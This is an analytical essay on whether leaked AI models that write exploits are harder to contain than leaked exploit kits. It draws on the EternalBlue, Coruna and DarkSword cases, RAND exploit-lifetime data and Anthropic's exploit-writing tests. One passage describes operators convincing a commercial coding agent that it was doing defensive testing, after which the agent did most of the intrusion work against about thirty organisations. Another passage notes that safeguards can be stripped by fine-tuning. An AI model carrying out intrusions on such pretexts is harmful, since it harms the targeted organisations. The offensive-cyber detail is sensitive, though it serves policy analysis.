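# Whether AI-built offensive cyber capabilities would be harder or easier to contain

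## Exploits, AI models that write them, and what containment means

Offensive cyber capability is the ability to get into a computer system against its owner's wishes and do things there, such as read messages, copy files or shut machines down. Until recently, a government's offensive capability consisted of skilled people and the tools they wrote or bought. If a tool leaks, criminals and rival governments can use it until software makers fix the flaws it depends on and users install the fixes. AI models can now find such flaws and write such tools, so a leaked model can be used to make new tools. People disagree about whether this makes a leak harder or easier to contain, and the answer depends a good deal on what "contain" means.

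A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that someone could use to make a system do what its owner did not intend. An exploit is working code, or a procedure, that takes advantage of a particular vulnerability. A vulnerability can remain in a program for decades without causing harm if nobody finds it, and an exploit stops working on a machine once the owner fixes the vulnerability it uses.

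### From a flaw to an installed fix

A flaw in WebKit, the software that displays web pages on an iPhone, shows the usual path. The public register of vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2024-23222. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026), which analyzes a kit of iPhone hacking tools, the flaw began as a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker. (The word can also mean an exploit that relies on one.) Defenders have no fix to install for a zero-day and often don't know that anything is wrong.

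After finding a flaw in a phone, an attacker still needs an exploit to get in. A sophisticated one can take a person days or weeks to write, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a briefing from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Modern systems also have several layers of defence, so attackers often need a chain of exploits, each of which opens the way for the next. The kit that Google analysed held 23 exploits in five chains. Within a chain, one exploit attacked the browser, another escaped the sandbox (a walled-off area that limits what the browser can touch), and others attacked the core of the operating system.

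Then the maker learns of the flaw, perhaps because a researcher reports it or someone detects an attack. Apple released its fix for the WebKit flaw in iOS 17.3 on 22 January 2024 and credited no outside researcher. From that day the flaw was an n-day, a publicly known vulnerability that the maker has usually fixed but that remains open on every system that has not installed the fix. Publishing a fix alerts attackers as well as users, so the patch gap, the time between a fix becoming visible to the public and its reaching users, is dangerous.

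Organisations can also take a long time to install fixes. Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report, according to SecurityWeek, put the median time to fix a flaw that attackers were already using at 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier, and found that organisations fully patched only 26% of vulnerabilities. Hospitals and utilities have particular trouble because installing an update can mean taking a system offline. In a survey cited by IAPS, only 15% of organisations that run operational technology, the equipment behind power grids and water plants, applied patches monthly or more often. In February 2025, Google caught an exploit for the WebKit flaw on its way to a phone running iOS 17.2, some thirteen months after Apple's fix.

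Attackers sometimes exploit vulnerabilities before a fix is available. SecurityWeek also cites the security firm Mandiant's estimate that the average exploit now appears seven days before the vulnerability it targets is publicly disclosed.

### Why states matter

A state that discovers a vulnerability can stop this path at the first step by telling nobody. In the United States, the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, a charter released in 2017, sets out how officials choose between telling the vendor, in the expectation of a patch, and temporarily restricting the information for uses such as intelligence collection and military operations. The charter favours disclosure unless the government has a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. It also allows steps in between, such as telling certain organisations how to protect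 themselves without revealing the vulnerability. According to IAPS, China funnels newly discovered vulnerabilities to the state, which either reports them to developers or keeps them for offensive operations. States with enough money can also buy zero-days that others have found.

While a state keeps a software flaw secret, the maker has no reason to work on a fix, so if the exploit escapes, every user of the software may be exposed at once. Governments have already faced this problem. In 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that most observers attributed to the US National Security Agency (NSA) (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*).

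The same governments now take an interest in AI models. The newsletter writer Tom Uren (2026), in *America's Next Top (Cyber) Model*, argued that the NSA and the military's Cyber Command need access to every American AI company's models because nobody can tell which firm will lead next. In October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure or government networks. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, quote Charles Li, an analyst at the security firm TeamT5, as saying that Beijing increasingly regards such capabilities as strategic assets. One large difference from the older arsenals is that private companies built the leading models and sell access to them, so a state may have to worry about losses from premises it does not control.

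### Models, harnesses and who holds the weights

A trained AI model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts billions of these numbers until the model performs well. RAND, an American research organisation, calls weights the "crown jewels" of an AI developer's work, because a thief who takes them gets the result of all the spending on data, research and computing without repeating it. Anyone with the file and enough suitable computers can run the model without the developer's involvement.

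A language model only takes in and produces text. To break into anything, it needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and a way of working through a long task. A model and its harness together form an agent. An espionage campaign that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected in September 2025 shows how a model and its harness divide the work. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the operators, whom Anthropic judged to be a Chinese state-sponsored group, built a framework around Anthropic's commercial coding agent and convinced the model that it was doing defensive testing. The system then did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work against about thirty organisations, though only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Independent analysts found the tools unsophisticated and largely open source. They saw the novelty in how the operators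 had put the pieces together and in the volume of work.

An exploit-generating system is an AI agent that can find vulnerabilities and write new exploits. The best-known model for running one is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and offered only to selected organisations. A fixed arsenal, the older kind of capability, is a finite collection of finished exploits and tools.

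Most people who use a powerful model never touch its weights. They send requests to the company's computers, and the company can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. Makers of open-weight models instead publish the weights for download. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compares a model to a helper. Some companies control your dealings with the helper, he says, while others let you take it home and do whatever you want with it. Once the files have spread widely, the developer has less power to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards against misuse, according to The Straits Times' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

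In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic that it needed licences before it could provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everybody, and businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. No government could have cut off access to a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. A stolen closed model would be about as hard to contain as an open-weight one, and the thief would face none of the legal or commercial pressures that encourage companies to be careful. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), nobody had publicly confirmed such a theft as of December 2025.

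### The four parts of containment

Containment covers four different jobs, and a government can succeed at one while failing at another.

The most obvious meaning of containment is keeping the capability in. For a fixed arsenal, this takes secrecy and guarded computers, while for a model it takes protecting the weights and controlling who may use the hosted version. A developer can go further and hold back part of the ability. The Chinese company Moonshot says it removed cyber-related data from the training of its open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro, which then scored 81.0% on the company's own hacking benchmark, against 90.5% for a similar version without the removal. Nobody outside the company has verified the figures, and the drop is modest for a model that anyone can download.

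A provider can withdraw the capability from users who only ever had access to it, as the June shutdown showed. Withdrawing it is nearly impossible once a user has a copy, because exploit code and model weights are both files, and deleting one copy leaves the others intact.

A software maker can disable an exploit, wherever it has gone, by fixing the flaw and getting users to install the fix. No single fix can disable a model this way. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists some possible substitutes, such as models that run only on particular hardware and models that resist fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples, which can change a model's skills or what it refuses to do). A developer would have to build these in before losing control of the model.

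Once a capability has gotten out and still works, defenders can only limit the harm. They can warn likely victims, block the attackers' servers, isolate infected machines and restore what the attackers damaged.

The iPhone kit, which its developers named Coruna, shows that patches can limit the harm from an exploit kit even after it has spread. Google first saw parts of it in February 2025, in use by a surveillance vendor's customer. That summer a suspected Russian espionage group was using the same kit through compromised Ukrainian websites, and by the end of the year a financially motivated group operating from China had put it on a large set of fake finance sites to hunt for cryptocurrency wallets. Google does not know how the kit spread, though it suspects an active market in second-hand exploits. Efforts to keep the kit from spreading failed badly, and nobody recovered it. But Ars Technica's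 *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026) reports that Apple had patched all the flaws by the time Google saw Coruna in use, so the kit did nothing on an up-to-date iPhone, though it remained formidable on phones running iOS 17.2.1 or earlier.

Mostly ordinary measures limited the harm. Google added the attackers' websites to the list browsers use to warn visitors, and it worked with Ukraine's cyber response agency to clean up the compromised ones. The kit also stopped if it detected that a phone was in Lockdown Mode, Apple's optional high-security setting. Google warns that, despite the patches, several groups now have the kit's advanced techniques and can adapt them to newly found vulnerabilities. So even when a fixed set of exploits leaks, some know-how spreads along with the finished tools.

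### Harder or easier

The two sides disagree about how easily a capability gets out and, above all, about what its new owner can do with it and for how long. Neither side's argument depends on being able to recall a copied file.

On one view, an AI model is harder to contain than an exploit kit because it can keep producing new exploits. Once all the flaws behind Coruna are fixed, the kit no longer works on updated phones, whereas a model whose latest exploit has stopped working can look for another flaw. IAPS points out that a state with enough computing power could search a target's particular software for flaws on demand, with no need for a stockpile. Someone who obtains a model can also remove its safeguards. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) reports that researchers have done this with relatively few fine-tuning examples while keeping the models' full abilities. Aspen Digital notes that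 no provider is watching when people run downloaded open-weight models that can find zero-days and write exploits. In *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model of that class running on a desk. He was writing in June 2026, the week the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was speeding up attacks.

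The opposing view starts from the resources a model needs to be useful. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Even when compressed to half a byte each, as is common, they take up about 1.4 terabytes, far more than an exploit kit that can be delivered through a web page. Running such a model takes powerful hardware, and getting good results takes more. IAPS cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a tenfold increase in the computing budget improved performance on simulated attacks by up to 59%. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, adds that models now depend on tools and infrastructure as well as weights, so a thief who has only the weights may have an incomplete system. Defenders can also use these models. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight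 models to investigate because the safeguards on leading closed models had misclassified its defensive work as an attack. ORF Middle East, a think tank, accordingly treats wider distribution of cyber-capable models as a security priority. A thief may also gain less if many parties can search the same software. More of them will find the same flaws independently, which specialists call rediscovery, and IAPS expects individual zero-days to lose some of their strategic value as a result.

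## What happens after a fixed set of exploits leaks

To disable an exploit, according to Hall and Rowe's *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons*, the target must detect the attack, find the vulnerability, take the weapon apart to learn how to recognise it, and then create and install a patch.

If someone publishes an exploit, defenders can read its code instead of having to catch an attack in progress or guess from a few traces which flaw it used. They still have to fix the flaw and get the fix onto people's machines, which is slow. Leaked exploits can therefore remain fully effective for years against targets that haven't installed the fixes, while being useless against those that have.

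### How defenders wear down a leaked collection

A fixed arsenal is finite, so once it is public, anyone can list its contents. Check Point Research's *Brokers in the Shadows* (2017) matches the NSA tools that the Shadow Brokers put online to the flaws they use and the rules that detect them. Google Threat Intelligence Group listed the exploits in the Coruna iPhone kit, giving each one's code name, the iPhone software it works on and, where known, the version that fixed the flaw.

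Google could name the fix for 18 of Coruna's 23 exploits. The other five all bypass the same Apple memory protection and are of little use without one of the kit's browser exploits. Apple's fixes had disabled all of those browser exploits. Defenders don't need to fix every flaw a kit uses, because blocking one exploit in a chain stops the whole chain until somebody replaces that exploit.

Detection rules help protect unpatched machines. Each rule describes something distinctive about a tool, such as a pattern in its code or network traffic, and security software blocks whatever matches. Coruna's developers scrambled the kit's text in a simple but unusual way, and Google published a rule that looks for that scrambling, along with fingerprints of the kit's files and the addresses of its servers.

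The people who pick up leaked tools also tend to be careless with them. Coruna's criminal users once put the debug version online with all its internal code names readable, which is how Google learned the kit's name. Defenders get many more chances to capture an exploit used by many groups than one that a single careful agency uses a few times a year.

But a rule written for the leaked tool may miss a rewritten version, and some attackers make the effort to rewrite it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes how customers of a Turkish surveillance company used a second iPhone kit, DarkSword, in a form that encrypted the exploits on their way to the phone.

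### The Shadow Brokers leak by date

In August 2016, the Shadow Brokers published a sample of hacking tools and offered to auction the rest. If the tools were the NSA's, the agency had good reason to think someone else had them. Software makers could not tell from the sample what the unsold files contained.

In March 2017, Microsoft released a critical update, MS17-010, that fixed several flaws in how Windows handles SMB, a widely used system for transferring files between computers. On 14 April, the Shadow Brokers gave away a large part of the collection, including EternalBlue, an exploit for one of those flaws. EternalBlue was already an n-day when it became public, because Microsoft had released the fix a month earlier. Another tool in the collection, EclipsedWing, used a flaw that Microsoft had fixed in 2008.

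The first large wave of attacks came on 21 April, a week after the release. Check Point Research thinks the attackers were probably installing DoublePulsar, a backdoor (a hidden way back into a computer) from the same leak. It says more than 400,000 computers in about 150 countries were infected before mid-May, but it gives no source for the number and could not tell whether one attacker or several were responsible.

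WannaCry, ransomware that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them, began spreading on 12 May and infected many of the computers that already had the backdoor. Six days later, less than five weeks after the leak, a package called EternalRocks combined several of the leaked scanning tools and exploits with DoublePulsar.

NotPetya followed in June. Jacobs's *Leaked government-grade iPhone hacking tools now used to steal crypto and data* names EternalBlue as the exploit behind both outbreaks. NotPetya could also spread with passwords taken from infected machines, so it reached some computers that had the patch. Its damage is therefore a poor measure of how many computers were still vulnerable to EternalBlue.

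EternalBlue was still doing serious harm two months after the fix, and NotPetya still used it after three. Its usable life was at least that long, since these figures come from two famous attacks and don't show when the last vulnerable computer disappeared. Attackers needed only a week to begin using the tools on a large scale. Many owners had not installed the update after a month, and Check Point Research says many were unable to.

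Detection rules may have blocked some attacks in the meantime. Check Point, which sells network security products, released rules covering the SMB flaws in March, when Microsoft released its fix. Its first rules for the leaked tools came on 27 April, six days after the first wave. The company says the earlier rules protected its customers from WannaCry. It is describing its own product, but the claim is plausible because a rule that blocks any attempt to use a flaw works whichever tool is used.

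### How long exploits lasted before AI

Two pieces of research on how quickly exploits expire predate AI models that can search for flaws, so their numbers and arguments come from a period when people did nearly all of that work.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND report by Ablon and Bogart (2017), is based on the records of a private group that finds vulnerabilities and writes exploits for them. Outsiders almost never see such records. Ablon and Bogart call the group BUSBY to protect its identity. Some of BUSBY's researchers had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products. The data covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, leaving out 20 to 30 that were too sensitive to share.

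The researchers looked for each exploit's birth date (when someone found the flaw and judged it worth exploiting) and death date (when an outsider made the flaw public). Three analysts searched vulnerability registers, mailing lists and the web for the death dates, spending 30 to 45 minutes on each flaw.

More than half of the flaws were still unknown to the public when the data ended in March 2016, and leaving them out would make the average lifetime too short. Ablon and Bogart therefore used survival analysis, a method common in medical trials, where some patients are still alive when the study ends. Their model assumes that the risk of a flaw becoming public is constant over time. Under that assumption, the estimated average lifetime is the total time all the exploits were observed, divided by the number whose flaws became public. For example, if a collection was observed for a total of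 1,000 exploit-years and the flaws behind 100 exploits became public, the estimate would be ten years.

The 127 exploits with good enough dates lasted an average of 6.9 years, with a likely range of 5.39 to 8.84 for that average. A quarter lasted no more than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. No characteristic of a flaw, such as its type or the platform it affected, reliably predicted how long it would last, though the sample may have been too small to show a pattern.

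They also measured rediscovery and found that, in a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.76% of the vulnerabilities in the stockpile. The figure depends heavily on the length of time chosen, ranging from 0.87% over 90 days to 40% over the full 14 years. It also varied a lot from year to year, with a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points.

On these figures, an agency holding 100 zero-days would lose about six in an ordinary year because somebody else found the same flaws. A public leak would expose all 100 on one day. The 6.9-year figure measures how long an exploit can stay secret. RAND counts an exploit as dead once it is published, so the figure can't be used to predict how long one stays usable after a leak. That depends on how fast people install fixes.

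Some vulnerabilities will never be fixed because the product's maker no longer issues updates. Ablon and Bogart call these "immortal." Others disappear from the newest version when programmers rewrite the code but remain in older copies still in use. An exploit for either kind can keep working on old machines long after it leaks.

The numbers need to be treated with caution because they describe one group's collection. The researchers could not test most of the exploits on current software, and any disclosure they missed would make an exploit's life look longer than it was. They had no rival government's stockpile to compare, so they used public discoveries to estimate how often a rival would hold the same flaws, and they called that assumption weak. Outsiders also found flaws from after 2008 faster than earlier ones, so the rate may have been rising before AI played any part.

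Ablon and Bogart could not tell whether the rediscovery rate is low because vulnerabilities are so plentiful that two searchers rarely find the same one, or because they are so hard to find that few searchers find any. If they are plentiful, fixing one leaked flaw protects people only modestly, since an attacker can find another. Finding and exploiting another flaw still took skilled labour. Once a researcher had found a usable flaw, the median time to a working exploit was 22 days, and about a tenth of the exploits took more than 90.

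In *A Matter of Time*, the political scientist Max Smeets argues on theoretical grounds that the ability of cyberweapons to cause harm is more temporary than that of other weapons. How long a cyberweapon lasts depends partly on the vulnerability it uses, the access it needs and the payload (the part that does the damage) it carries, and partly on who is attacking and who is defending. EternalBlue illustrates the defender's role, since the same code failed against a company that had patched in March but worked against one that had not.

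Smeets concludes that short-lived weapons favour great powers, change countries' incentives to cooperate on offensive tools, and require a different pattern of funding from conventional arms. A plausible reason for the great powers' advantage is that rich states can more easily keep paying for replacements. He also suggests that the weapons' short life may help explain why states have deployed cyberweapons so much less than espionage tools.

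RAND's finding that exploits have long lives is compatible with Smeets's emphasis on short ones. An exploit can go unnoticed for seven years and still lose most of its value to a government within weeks of being exposed, because the targets governments care about most are often the quickest to patch. Criminals who will take anyone's money can choose from many more targets that are slow to patch.

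### Finished exploits sold or leaked in 2025 and 2026

Some losses never become public, and defenders must then go through all of Hall and Rowe's steps. In October 2025, Peter Williams, an Australian who had run a US defence contractor's exploit business, pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets. According to the Department of Justice's February 2026 press release, *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, he stole eight exploit components over three years and sold them to a Russian broker for cryptocurrency. His employer had meant to sell them only to the US government and selected allies. The broker advertises itself as a reseller to customers including the Russian government. CyberScoop, a security news site, identifies the employer as Trenchant, a unit of the defence company L3Harris, and describes what he stole as eight zero-day exploits.

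The department put the employer's loss at $35 million, and a US attorney said the tools would have given Russia access to "millions of digital devices". The US Treasury sanctioned the broker, but none of this disables the exploits. As Lawfare notes, the department has not said which ones Williams sold, so outside defenders don't know which exploits to defend against and have no code to write detection rules from. Williams's employer presumably knows what it lost. The US government could warn the software makers, but their fixes would also stop the government and its allies from using the exploits.

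The contracts between Williams and the broker included further payments for follow-on support. Buyers pay for support because an update to the target software can break an exploit even if the software's maker never noticed the flaw, and someone skilled then has to repair it. A fixed set of stolen exploits therefore also stops working over time as the software is updated, though more slowly if the thief is still available to repair them.

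Coruna reached its later users privately too, though it ended up on public websites where Google could collect it. Who built it is unconfirmed. Rocky Cole, a former NSA employee who co-founded the phone security company iVerify, believes it was very likely built for a US customer or sold to one. Jacobs reports that Cole bases this partly on its English-speaking authors and on similarities to code that public reporting has linked to US government programmes. Cole compares its escape to that of EternalBlue. iVerify estimates that attackers compromised tens of thousands of phones with it.

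DarkSword went from a few well-resourced users to the open internet in about four months. Google first saw it in November 2025, in attacks on people in Saudi Arabia through a fake Snapchat site. Customers of the Turkish surveillance company used it in Turkey and Malaysia, and the suspected Russian espionage group that had used Coruna used it against visitors to Ukrainian websites. Google reported the flaws to Apple in late 2025. Apple released fixes for the six vulnerabilities between July 2025 and February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *DarkSword* (2026).

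Researchers described the kit publicly on 18 March 2026. Within a week, a newer version was on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Help Net Security's *An Instagram ad was all it took* (2026). Every flaw it used already had a fix, as with EternalBlue. But the researchers estimated that 220 to 270 million iPhones were running older software and might be vulnerable (Jacobs, *New iPhone spyware Darksword spread through hacked websites, putting millions at risk*).

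Criminals then found ways to reach those phones in bulk. In one case, an infection began when an Instagram ad loaded as the user scrolled. By November 2026, three-quarters of the spyware that iVerify detected came from criminals looking for passwords or cryptocurrency. iVerify found about one infection per 1,000 consumer devices it monitored, though people who install a phone security app may not be typical.

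In *MoldyRoost*, Roshan and Stein (2026) followed one criminal operation that bought online ads to deliver Coruna and DarkSword. They tied more than 480 advertising domains to it between 12 May and 17 November 2026, with targets in over 47 countries. Its operators tracked which sales channel had brought in each stolen cryptocurrency wallet. Operators who track their returns this closely would probably stop buying ads if too few phones were still vulnerable.

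The table shows how old the fixes were when attackers were still using each tool. For DarkSword, age is the time since the last of Apple's six fixes, and for Coruna, the time since the fix for its newest browser exploit.

| Tool | Fix available | Later use | Time since fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| EternalBlue | March 2017 | WannaCry, May 2017 | about 2 months |
| EternalBlue | March 2017 | NotPetya, June 2017 | about 3 months |
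| DarkSword | February 2026 | Criminal ad campaigns, November 2026 | about 9 months |
| Coruna | January 2024 | Criminal ad campaigns, November 2026 | about 34 months |

The rows measure slightly different things. EternalBlue could spread between computers across a network, so attackers did a great deal of damage in a short time. The iPhone kits need each victim to load a web page, and their operators can keep collecting victims for as long as old phones stay in use. Attempted use also doesn't prove that an attack succeeded. On 16 November 2026, attackers hijacked scripts on the websites of 178 organisations and served both kits to visiting iPhones, but iLounge's *Big Security Breach Targeted iPad and iPhone Users* had no information on whether any phone was compromised.

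One of the MoldyRoost operation's servers exposed its source code in mid-November, which let Roshan and Stein see how its operators dealt with phones the leaked kits could no longer reach. A selector assigned each version of the iPhone software to one of four kits: Coruna, DarkSword and two newer ones, SilkPath and GhostWave. A code comment described SilkPath as filling the gap after Coruna, and GhostWave reused DarkSword's loader to target phones with the DarkSword fixes. Important files for both newer kits were missing from the exposed code, so it is unclear how well they work. If they do work, someone has done what Google warned about in March and fitted new exploits into an old framework. They would have needed new iPhone vulnerabilities and the skill to use them, neither of which came with the leaked files.

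## What changes when the leaked thing can produce new exploits

The leaked kits that the MoldyRoost operators used had no way to replace the exploits that Apple's fixes disabled. An exploit-generating system can supply replacements, and a small calculation illustrates how much difference that makes. Its inputs are invented because nobody has published real ones, so how the two cases behave is more informative than the exact totals.

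### A stock that runs down and a stock that refills

Suppose a fixed arsenal of A exploits leaks, and each one stays usable for T months on average. Suppose also that the risk of an exploit failing stays constant over time, as Ablon and Bogart assumed about flaws becoming public. The number still usable after t months is then

A·e^(−t/T)

where e is a constant, about 2.72. After T months about 37% of the exploits still work, after 2T months about 14%, and the number keeps falling towards zero.

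Now suppose a leaked system starts with no exploits and produces g new ones a month. If its owner has N usable exploits, the owner gains g a month and loses about N/T. At first N is small, so it rises. Once N reaches g·T, the losses equal the gains and the stock levels off. On the way there, the number of usable exploits is

g·T·(1−e^(−t/T))

The table uses A = 20 and g = 4, first with a usable life of six months and then with half that.

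| Months since the leak | Arsenal, T = 6 | System, T = 6 | Arsenal, T = 3 | System, T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.9 | 3.7 | 14.3 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 12.1 | 9.4 | 7.4 | 7.6 |
| 6 | 7.4 | 15.2 | 2.7 | 10.4 |
| 12 | 2.7 | 20.8 | 0.4 | 11.8 |
| 24 | 0.4 | 23.6 | under 0.1 | 12.0 |

If exploits last six months on average, the leaked arsenal is the bigger threat for a little over three and a half months. A lot of damage can happen in that time, since WannaCry came only four weeks after the EternalBlue leak, and a thief who wants to attack quickly would prefer the finished exploits. After a year, the system is the bigger threat, because only about 2.7 of the 20 leaked exploits still work, while whoever has the system has about 21 working exploits.

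Halving T, for example by getting people to install fixes faster, cuts the number of usable exploits after one year by about 86% for the arsenal and about 43% for the system. The 86% depends partly on measuring at exactly one year. Over its whole life, the arsenal provides A·T exploit-months (one exploit usable for one month), so halving T cuts its total from 120 to 60. Halving T also eventually halves the system's stock, from 24 usable exploits to 12. But the arsenal's 60 exploit-months run out, whereas the system provides 12 more every month for as long as it runs. To get the system down to 2.7 usable exploits through patching alone, defenders would have to cut T to about three weeks.

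Four exploits a month is roughly what three of BUSBY's exploit writers could have produced with a ready supply of flaws, since their median time from flaw to working exploit was 22 days. Even at one exploit a month, the system's owner would have about five usable exploits after a year, nearly twice as many as the arsenal's owner.

Using the same T for both cases is a simplification. Defenders can read the code of a published arsenal, but they can't read an exploit that a thief has just made and kept secret. A secret exploit for a zero-day will probably last longer than a leaked one, but an exploit for a recently fixed flaw may last a much shorter time because users are already installing the fix.

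### What the calculation leaves out

The supply of flaws is limited, but the formula treats it as endless. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports fixing an unprecedented number of hidden security bugs in the browser with the help of AI models. If software makers fix the easy flaws first, g should fall.

The formula also treats new exploits as free, but making one takes computing time, whereas running a finished exploit again costs almost nothing. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an exploit for the Linux operating system that took Anthropic's model less than a day and cost under $2,000. A criminal gang could afford four of those a month. But failed attempts cost money too. A thousand runs searching for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security,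 cost just under $20,000. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have picked it out in advance. A thief with stolen weights wouldn't pay Anthropic's prices but would still need the computers.

Perhaps the biggest omission is what the thief could already do. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, beating two leading American models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests writing exploits, it ranked behind only those two among the models Z.ai tested. If a thief can already make g₀ exploits a month with some other model, the stolen one adds only (g − g₀)·T in the long run. With g₀ = 3, it adds 6 exploits instead of 24.

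This subtraction assumes that both models make exploits of the same quality. If the weaker model can only attack badly protected systems, a thief might gain a lot from the stronger one even though the two produce similar numbers of exploits each month.

### Claude Mythos Preview on Firefox

Much of the public evidence that AI models can write exploits in quantity comes from Anthropic's tests of its own model, Mythos Preview. Carlini and colleagues started with flaws that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from web pages. Mozilla had fixed them all in the next version. The researchers measured how often each model could turn the flaws into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got part of the way in 29 more.

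The target was a stand-in for one part of Firefox, without the browser's sandbox or its other layers of defence. An attacker would have needed at least one more exploit to reach the rest of a real user's computer.

The 181 successes also aren't 181 different exploits. According to *Firefox 147*, GitHub user hugobowne's summary of the test described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, there were 250 trials, five for each of 50 types of crash, so the success rate was 72.4%. In *Section 3*, hugobowne adds that almost every successful run used the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed them, the rate of full success fell to 4.4%.

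g has to count different exploits, because one fix can disable many copies of the same one. The Firefox test therefore gives a poor estimate of g. It does show that Mythos Preview can reliably turn a good flaw into a working exploit, which Opus 4.6 could almost never do.

Anthropic ran other tests that give better evidence of variety. In one, each model got a single try at each of roughly 7,000 entry points into about a thousand open-source projects. The researchers graded the worst crash on a five-step scale, with the top step meaning complete control of what the program does next. Mythos Preview reached the top step on ten separate programs, all fully patched. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached the third step once and never went higher.

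Researchers gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. It picked out 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. It may have written some of them partly from memory, since the researchers noticed that it referred to published walkthroughs in a few cases. They also warn that the exploits are specific to one build of the kernel and would probably break if someone recompiled it with different settings.

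After several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, Mythos Preview had found many flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but the kernel's layers of defence kept it from turning any of them into a working remote exploit. But on FreeBSD, another operating system, it found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw that let anyone on the internet take full control of certain servers. This took several hours, and nobody helped after the first request.

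Anthropic also says that engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit in the morning. If that is typical, someone who steals the model's weights may not need much security expertise to produce exploits.

Outsiders could check little of this at the time. Software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws, so Anthropic kept most of the details secret. For some flaws, it published a cryptographic fingerprint of the relevant document. Once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can confirm that the company had it in April, but until then the fingerprint doesn't show that the exploit works.

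### Exploits made from patches

By comparing software before and after an update, a skilled attacker can work out what the maker changed and why, then write an exploit to use against anyone who hasn't updated yet. This used to be slow work for specialists. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers tested how well AI models could do it.

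The first half used 18 security patches to Firefox's JavaScript engine, all of which Mozilla had made public at least 90 days earlier. Each model got the code changes, Mozilla's severity rating and working copies of the engine from before and after the fix, but no internet access. The first task was to produce a crash that happened only in the unpatched copy, which would show that the model had found the right flaw. The second was to turn the crash into an exploit that read a secret from a file the engine shouldn't be able to reach, and that again worked only on the unpatched copy.

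Mythos Preview produced crashes for 14 of the 18 patches, the first in about 12 minutes and all of them in about three hours. It then wrote eight working exploits in roughly 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. The Firefox release containing that fix reached users 18 days after the fix became public. Of the five other Claude models in the test, Opus 4.8 wrote two exploits, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 wrote one each, and the other two wrote none.

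The three best models also attempted the crash test 50 times per flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so on only one. A more reliable model wastes less computing time on failed runs, so a thief with limited hardware would get a higher g from it.

Windows was a harder test because Microsoft doesn't publish its source code. The researchers took 21 flaws in the Windows kernel from January and February 2026, after every model's training data ended, so none could have read about them. They gave each model the old and new versions of the files, some automatically reconstructed code and Microsoft's short public notice. Mythos Preview crashed the machine with 18 of the flaws within six hours, for about $2,200. It then built eight complete exploit chains that gave an ordinary user's account full control of the machine, for $15,700 in total,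 or about $2,000 each. No other model completed one, although Opus 4.8 came close several times.

Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview produced crashes for 13 of those 14 and a full exploit chain for one that Microsoft had rated unlikely. Companies that use these ratings to decide what to patch first may be leaving exploitable flaws until last.

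Eight chains from two months of Windows patches is about four a month, which matches the value of g in the table. The match doesn't mean much, since the researchers picked the flaws and helped the model by giving it some prepared files. The results do suggest that the model wasn't limited by time. Anthropic's researchers estimate that Mythos Preview could have finished all eight before any machine on Microsoft's automatic update service had received the patch. A thief in that position would run short of new patches before running short of time, so g can also depend on how often software makers publish fixes.

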